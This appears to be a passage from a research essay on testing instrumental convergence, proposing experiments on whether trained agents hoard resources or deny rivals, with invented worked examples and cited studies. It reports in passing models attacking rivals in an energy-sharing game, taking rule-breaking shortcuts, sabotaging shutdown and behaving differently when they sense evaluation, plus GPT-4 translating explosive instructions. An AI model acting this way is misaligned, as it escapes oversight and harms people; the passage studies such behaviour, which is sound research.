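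Imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because the big developers' models learn from broadly similar text yet behave differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its last energy in 11 runs of 12, while GPT-4o shared in one and attacked in six. The training developers add afterward, to shape how a model treats people and follows instructions, more likely explains the difference. It could also explain why Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts.

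The results on useful and useless shortcuts are evidence against crude imitation, in which a model follows the wording of a scene more than the value of an action. They don't rule out subtler imitation. People mostly take shortcuts that help them, so a model that copies people well will do so too. Beyond some point, copying someone who reasons about means and ends is hard to tell apart from reasoning about them, and the difference may not matter much for predicting what an agent will do. It does matter for the convergence thesis, because that thesis concerns agents with nearly any goal, and all of these models learned from humans.

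None of these studies trained a language model by zero-sum self-play and then watched how it behaved in general-sum games, so they can't show whether that training makes a model more inclined to deny others resources when doing so no longer improves its score.

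## Experiments that would separate the three readings

Most of the experiments described so far can't rule out more than one of the three readings, because they were designed to answer other questions. To decide between the readings, researchers would take an agent that hoards and denies in some game, change one thing at a time, and compare a frozen copy of the agent with a retrained one after each change.

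| Change | Retrained agent, rules-only reading | Retrained agent, convergent reading | Frozen agent, habit reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only for winning | Gathers what helps it win | The same | Gathers as much as before |
| Own points in place of a relative score | Denies only where this raises its own points | The same | Denies even where it gains nothing |
| A goal that needs a small, fixed amount | Stops there, apart from a reserve against losses | The same | Gathers past that amount |
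| A resource that converts into nothing | Ignores it | The same | Keeps gathering it |
| A victory condition that punishes holdings | Gets rid of what it has | The same | Keeps gathering and loses |
| Many goals drawn at random, mechanics unchanged | Gathers or denies for few of the goals | Gathers or denies for most of the goals | Gathers or denies for nearly all of them, useful or not |

The last column describes frozen agents because the habit reading concerns behaviour that persists after training. On the other two readings, a frozen agent changes its behaviour as soon as it can tell that gathering or denying no longer helps.

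### Where the rules-only and convergent readings agree

In the first five rows, the rules-only and convergent readings both predict that a retrained agent will gather when gathering increases its reward and stop when it doesn't. Observing this behaviour therefore can't favour one reading over the other.

If a StarCraft agent rewarded only for winning learned to win without building an economy, the earlier agents must have been gathering because of their shaped rewards, and the game would no longer be an example of convergence. We can't settle this with the Dota 2 agent trained only on wins and losses unless we have figures for its gold.

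A goal that needs a fixed amount of a resource would not separate the two readings, even though people often describe convergence as a drive to get more and more. If an agent needs 500 minerals for one building, defenders of convergence expect it to gather more only if a surplus would raise its chance of success, such as when raiders might steal some. Critics expect the same, because the rules then make a reserve useful. Both sides also agree that a resource that buys nothing is useless, and that a good player would give away its pieces under a rule like that of losing chess, where a player wins by losing them all.

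The two readings predict different results only when researchers retrain agents on many goals unrelated to the game's own. The readings then differ on the share of those goals for which an agent would gather resources or keep them from others. Researchers can't estimate that share from a single goal, however carefully they choose it.

### Why each change needs a frozen and a retrained agent

Retraining shows what the new incentives favour. If an agent that learns from scratch under own-points scoring attacks its rivals, the attacks probably pay in that game. But it tells us nothing about what the original agent had learned. Freezing the original shows that, but a frozen agent that keeps mining may be right to do so. The two results have to be read together:

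| | Retrained agent gathers | Retrained agent does not gather |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent gathers | Gathering still pays, so there is no sign of a habit | The frozen agent has a habit, or a goal that its designers did not intend |
| Frozen agent does not gather | The frozen agent has missed a use for the resource | The frozen agent learned to gather only when it helps |

As with outcome devaluation, a frozen agent can't tell that a researcher has changed its reward function. One solution is to train the agent with its goal included in the input, as a line of text or a code, using a range of goals that resources help it reach. The researcher then freezes the agent and gives it goals that resources don't help it reach.

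Even then, a frozen agent that goes on gathering may be pursuing a learned goal that still makes resources useful, rather than acting out of habit. Many goals could have produced the same behaviour in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) calls these goals the training-compatible set. For an agent that always found the coin at the end of the level, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end.

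They consider an agent that can shut down or stay active in a situation from which it can't return to any state it met in training. Its training rewards don't constrain the values of the states ahead, so swapping those values gives another goal that fits its training equally well. Suppose the agent could reach n states that it can revisit again and again, and it discounts the future little enough. Then at least n out of every n + 1 training-compatible goals favour staying active. With three such states, that is at least three goals in four.

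This result concerns shutdown, but similar reasoning applies to resources. A frozen StarCraft agent may keep mining on a strange map because it learned to aim for a large base. To separate this from habit, the researcher would need situations where mining also works against the likely alternative goals, such as a map where every new building destroys an old one. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training selects a goal at random from the compatible set, and they would like to see research on how likely this is.

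It would help to retrain each agent twice, once from a fresh network and once from the original one. If the original network takes longer than the fresh one to stop gathering, the delay indicates how strongly the old behaviour persists. It would also help to measure behaviour at several stages of training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* followed a language model through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Its rate of instrumental behaviour was 25.0 per cent before training, 46.1 per cent after about 200 steps and 11.8 per cent at the end. A researcher who stopped at step 200 would have concluded that the training encouraged such behaviour, the opposite of what a comparison of only the start and end would suggest.

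### Measuring surplus and the price of denial

Measuring surplus holding requires an estimate of how much the agent can use. The researcher can limit how much the agent may hold and retrain it under a series of rising limits. Its return will rise with the limit until extra resources stop helping. If N is the lowest limit at which the return reaches its best level, and an agent with no limit holds H, then:

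surplus = H − N

The surplus is zero if H is no larger than N. Suppose an agent's return is 0.4 when it can hold at most two units, 0.7 when the limit is four, and 0.9 when the limit is six or more. It needs six, so if it holds nine when left alone, its surplus is three. This method counts a sensible reserve as need, because an agent that risks losing resources does better under a higher limit. Returns vary from run to run, so the researcher should decide in advance how small a gain counts as no gain.

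For denial, the useful measure is the price an agent pays per point of a rival's loss:

price = (A₀ − A₁) / (B₀ − B₁)

A₀ and B₀ are the points that the agent and its rival earn when the agent can't deny, and A₁ and B₁ are what they earn when it does. The ratio (A₀ − A₁) / (B₀ − B₁) is the number of points the agent gives up for each point its rival loses. If denial lowers the agent's points from 20 to 18 and the rival's from 30 to 20, the ratio is 2 / 10 = 0.2. A negative ratio means that the agent gains points by denying. The rival should play a fixed policy, since otherwise its learning would change the figures.

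An agent scored relative to a single rival breaks even when it gives up 1 of its own points for each point the rival loses. The break-even amount falls to 0.25 if the score is relative to the average of four rivals, and to 0 if only the agent's own points count. An agent that gives up more than this is making a mistake, following a habit or pursuing the rival's loss for its own sake.

The timing of the offer matters, because giving up points early may be an investment, as aiming at a rival was in Gathering. Defenders of convergence should therefore expect some agents to give up points for denial early in a game. On the last step, the agent has no later steps in which to benefit from weakening its rival. The researcher can then offer to take some of the agent's points in exchange for a larger loss to the rival, and raise the number of points until the agent refuses.

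### A small game with a hundred goals

A small game with invented numbers shows how the test with many goals would work. A yard has ten empty plots. The agent starts with two stones and can fetch up to eight more from a quarry, one per trip. It then lays any number of its stones, at most one to a plot, and the game ends. The researcher draws 100 goals at random, trains a new agent on each, and counts the agents that make at least one trip.

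Each of the ten plots is either covered or bare, so the yard can end up in 1,024 patterns. With two stones, the agent can make only 56 of them without a trip: one with no stones, ten with one stone and 45 with two.

If trips were free, an agent with no use for more stones would lose nothing by fetching some, and might do so by chance. The researcher therefore makes each trip slightly costly. Assuming that every agent learns the best plan, the expected counts depend on this cost and on how the researcher draws the goals. Each goal is worth between 0 and 1 before the cost of trips:

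| How the researcher draws the goals | Agents in 100 that fetch stones if trips cost almost nothing | If each trip costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 1,024 patterns gets its own random value | 95 | 40 |
| Each plot is equally likely to be wanted covered or bare, and every plot in its wanted state earns 0.1 | 95 | 95 |
| Only the number of covered plots matters, and each number from 0 to 10 gets its own random value | 73 | 63 |
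| As in the second row, but each plot has only a 1 in 10 chance of being wanted covered | 7 | 7 |

The mechanics are the same in every row, but the count ranges from 7 to 95. Someone could therefore support either reading by choosing how to draw the goals.

The drop from 95 to 40 in the first row comes from the penalty for each trip. The best of the 56 patterns within reach is usually worth about 0.98, so another pattern is seldom better by enough to make up for several trips. Most of these goals favour fetching stones, but only weakly. In the second row, each plot the agent puts right earns ten times what a trip takes away, so the penalty makes no difference. A count of agents should therefore come with a measure of how much reward they will give up to gather.

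Tarsney gives two conditions for drawing an agent's goals when we know nothing about them. Any assignment of values to outcomes should be as likely as the same values shuffled among the outcomes, and no assignment should be ruled out in advance except one in which the agent cares about nothing. Only the first method in the table meets both conditions. Tarsney doesn't require the values to be independent or uniform, as they are in this example, and other distributions would give different counts.

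This method still depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. If the yard had 20 plots, the agent could make only 211 of 1,048,576 patterns without a trip, and nearly every goal would favour fetching stones if trips carried almost no penalty. Yet stones would be no more useful to a typical builder than before. Thorstad makes a similar point about an old lady crossing the street. Adding blackmail and murder to the things a person could do to her multiplies the arrangements of values that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to be a criminal.

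Another approach is to use goals that people already have. Stephenson and colleagues in effect did this with their 695 board games. But the games differed in their mechanics as well as in how to win, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of changing only the goal.

### What a result of 70 in 100 would show

Suppose the researcher avoids choosing the method by asking a large number of people to write goals for the yard, without telling them the purpose of the study, and then picks 100 of these at random. Nobody can say beforehand how many will need more than two stones. Someone who thinks resources serve few goals will expect a low count, and someone who thinks they serve most will expect a high one, but neither should be certain of an exact figure. The following invented forecasts give each reading's probability for each range:

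| Retrained agents that fetch stones | Rules-only reading | Convergent reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 40% | 5% |
| 21 to 40 | 30% | 10% |
| 41 to 60 | 15% | 20% |
| 61 to 80 | 10% | 30% |
| 81 to 100 | 5% | 35% |

The average forecast is about 32 agents fetching stones on the rules-only reading and 66 on the convergent one. A result of 70 would be three times as likely on the convergent reading (30 per cent against 10). Someone who thought the two readings equally likely should then put about 75 per cent on the convergent one, and someone who gave it 20 per cent should move to about 43. A result of 15 would be eight times as likely on the rules-only reading, and should lower the first person's figure to about 11 per cent.

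The 100 goals all concern one yard, where stones are the only thing to build with, and they come from one group of people, so they should not be counted as 100 separate tests of the thesis. If they were, and a researcher took the convergent reading to mean that each goal has an 80 per cent chance of favouring stones and the rules-only reading to mean 30 per cent, the standard calculation would make a result of 70 in 100 about 30 trillion times as likely on the convergent reading. More goals would give a more exact count for that yard but hardly any more information about other situations. A second game by different designers, with a similar result, would be stronger evidence than another thousand goals. If it were independent of the first, it would multiply the odds by three again, and the person who started at 50 per cent would reach 90.

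The habit reading makes no prediction about agents trained from scratch. To test it, the researcher would train a single agent only on goals that need more than two stones, freeze it, and give it the same 100 goals. If it gathered stones for 96 of them, there would be at least 26 goals for which it gathered stones and the retrained agent did not, and the researcher would examine those cases for habit.

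### Telling payment from usefulness

Counting the agents that gather a resource doesn't show why they gather it, since an agent may need the resource or simply receive a reward for collecting it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides diagrams that can show the difference. Each has one node for the agent's decision, others for things in the world and others for the agent's reward, called utility. Arrows run from each node to the nodes it directly affects.

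In these diagrams, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on something if it can use its decision to influence that thing and thereby its reward. For example, it has an incentive to control its minerals if, under every best policy, changing only its minerals to the amount it would have had after some other decision would change its expected reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the thing to be controlled, to the reward.

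OpenAI Five earned reward for gold directly and also indirectly, through items that helped it win. The definition of an incentive covers both paths, so we have to look at the paths themselves to tell whether gold is rewarded directly, useful for winning, or both. Removing the reward for gold eliminates the direct path, but if the path through items remains, the agent still has a reason to gather gold as a means of winning.

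The diagram also shows when accumulated gold is not a sign of hoarding. Suppose gold bought no items and earned no reward, but players still received it for killing enemy heroes. Good players would finish with plenty of gold, but no arrow would lead from gold to reward, so they would have no incentive to control it. Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects like this one. A researcher who recorded only gold would mistake this side effect for hoarding.

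Denial works similarly. A relative score puts an arrow from the rival's points to the agent's reward, and scoring only the agent's own points deletes it. In Gathering another path remains, because removing the rival leaves more apples for the agent, which explains why agents in that game still learned to tag. Everitt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The system has an incentive to change people's opinions, because some opinions lead to more clicks. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. This removes the path through opinions but still gives the system a reason to recommend posts that people like.

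The diagrams show where an incentive could arise but not how strong it is, so they can't explain why a trip cost of 0.01 matters for some goals in the yard and not for others. They cover one decision at a time, although choosing a whole policy can count as one decision. Someone also has to know which arrows to draw, which is easier in a game with written rules than outside one.

A situation can create an incentive that a particular agent doesn't act on. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of what an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would find some other action just as good, provided that action were also certain to bring about the outcome. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

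They apply the idea to the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues. The agent that had learned to run to the end of the level still ran there when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped running to the end, as we'd expect if it intended to get the coin.

For hoarding, the researcher could give a StarCraft agent, at the start, all the minerals it would otherwise have mined. An agent that mined only to win would then have much less reason to mine, while one rewarded for each unit mined would have as much reason as before. An agent mining out of habit would also carry on, but the researcher can tell it from the rewarded agent by checking the reward function. For denial, the researcher could guarantee that the rival will soon leave the map anyway. If the agent then stops shooting,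 it was shooting to get rid of the rival. In a separate test, the researcher could guarantee the agent all the apples it can pick, and if it keeps shooting, shortage isn't the reason.

The test is harder to run on language models, since telling a model that an outcome is certain may also change its other inferences. Ward and colleagues describe a user who asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. More likely, the added remark made the request look suspicious.

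### What could spoil the results

A leftover shaping reward could make every agent gather, whatever its goal. Marklund and colleagues give an example in which a small reward likewise traps the agent at an intermediate step. If the researcher forgot to remove a reward of 0.02 for each stone fetched in the yard, and each trip carried a penalty of 0.01, all 100 agents would fetch all eight stones. The modified Stockfish had a similar flaw, because checkmate kept its infinite value. The researcher should check that extra holdings alone don't change the reward.

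Too little training has the opposite effect, since agents that haven't discovered a good plan look like agents with no use for resources. If 95 of the 100 goals favoured fetching stones but training found the plan for only six in ten of them, the researcher would count 57. This is more likely in real games, where the benefits of gathering come late. A short horizon can also hide denial, as in the maze of Harris and Suo. To check for too little training, the researcher could start half the agents from a policy that already gathers and half from one that doesn't. If the two halves end up behaving differently on the same goals, training either has not finished or has settled on the behaviour it started with.

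Language models may also recognise that they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reasoned about being evaluated and behaved differently when they did. They add that a model may be playing a role or misreading vague instructions. They report that later analysis of one well-known study of models resisting shutdown attributed much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions.

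Their own benchmark shows how to reduce these problems. The prompt gives only an ordinary task, and the agent discovers the obstacle and the shortcut in policy documents, logs and schedules. No single file contains both an opportunity to break the rules and an excuse for it. One version adds monitoring to test whether agents behave differently when watched. The official procedure worked in most versions, and agents completed 98.9 per cent of those runs, so the low rate of shortcuts isn't due to an inability to do the work. Comparing useful and useless shortcuts shows whether usefulness matters to an agent, even if it behaves more carefully than it would outside a test.

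An agent trained only on a game presumably doesn't know it is being tested, but it may behave oddly because something looks unfamiliar. The researcher should therefore also make a change that has no effect on the rules, such as recolouring the minerals. If a frozen agent gathers less after that change too, we can learn little from its reaction to a useless mineral about whether it knew what minerals were for.
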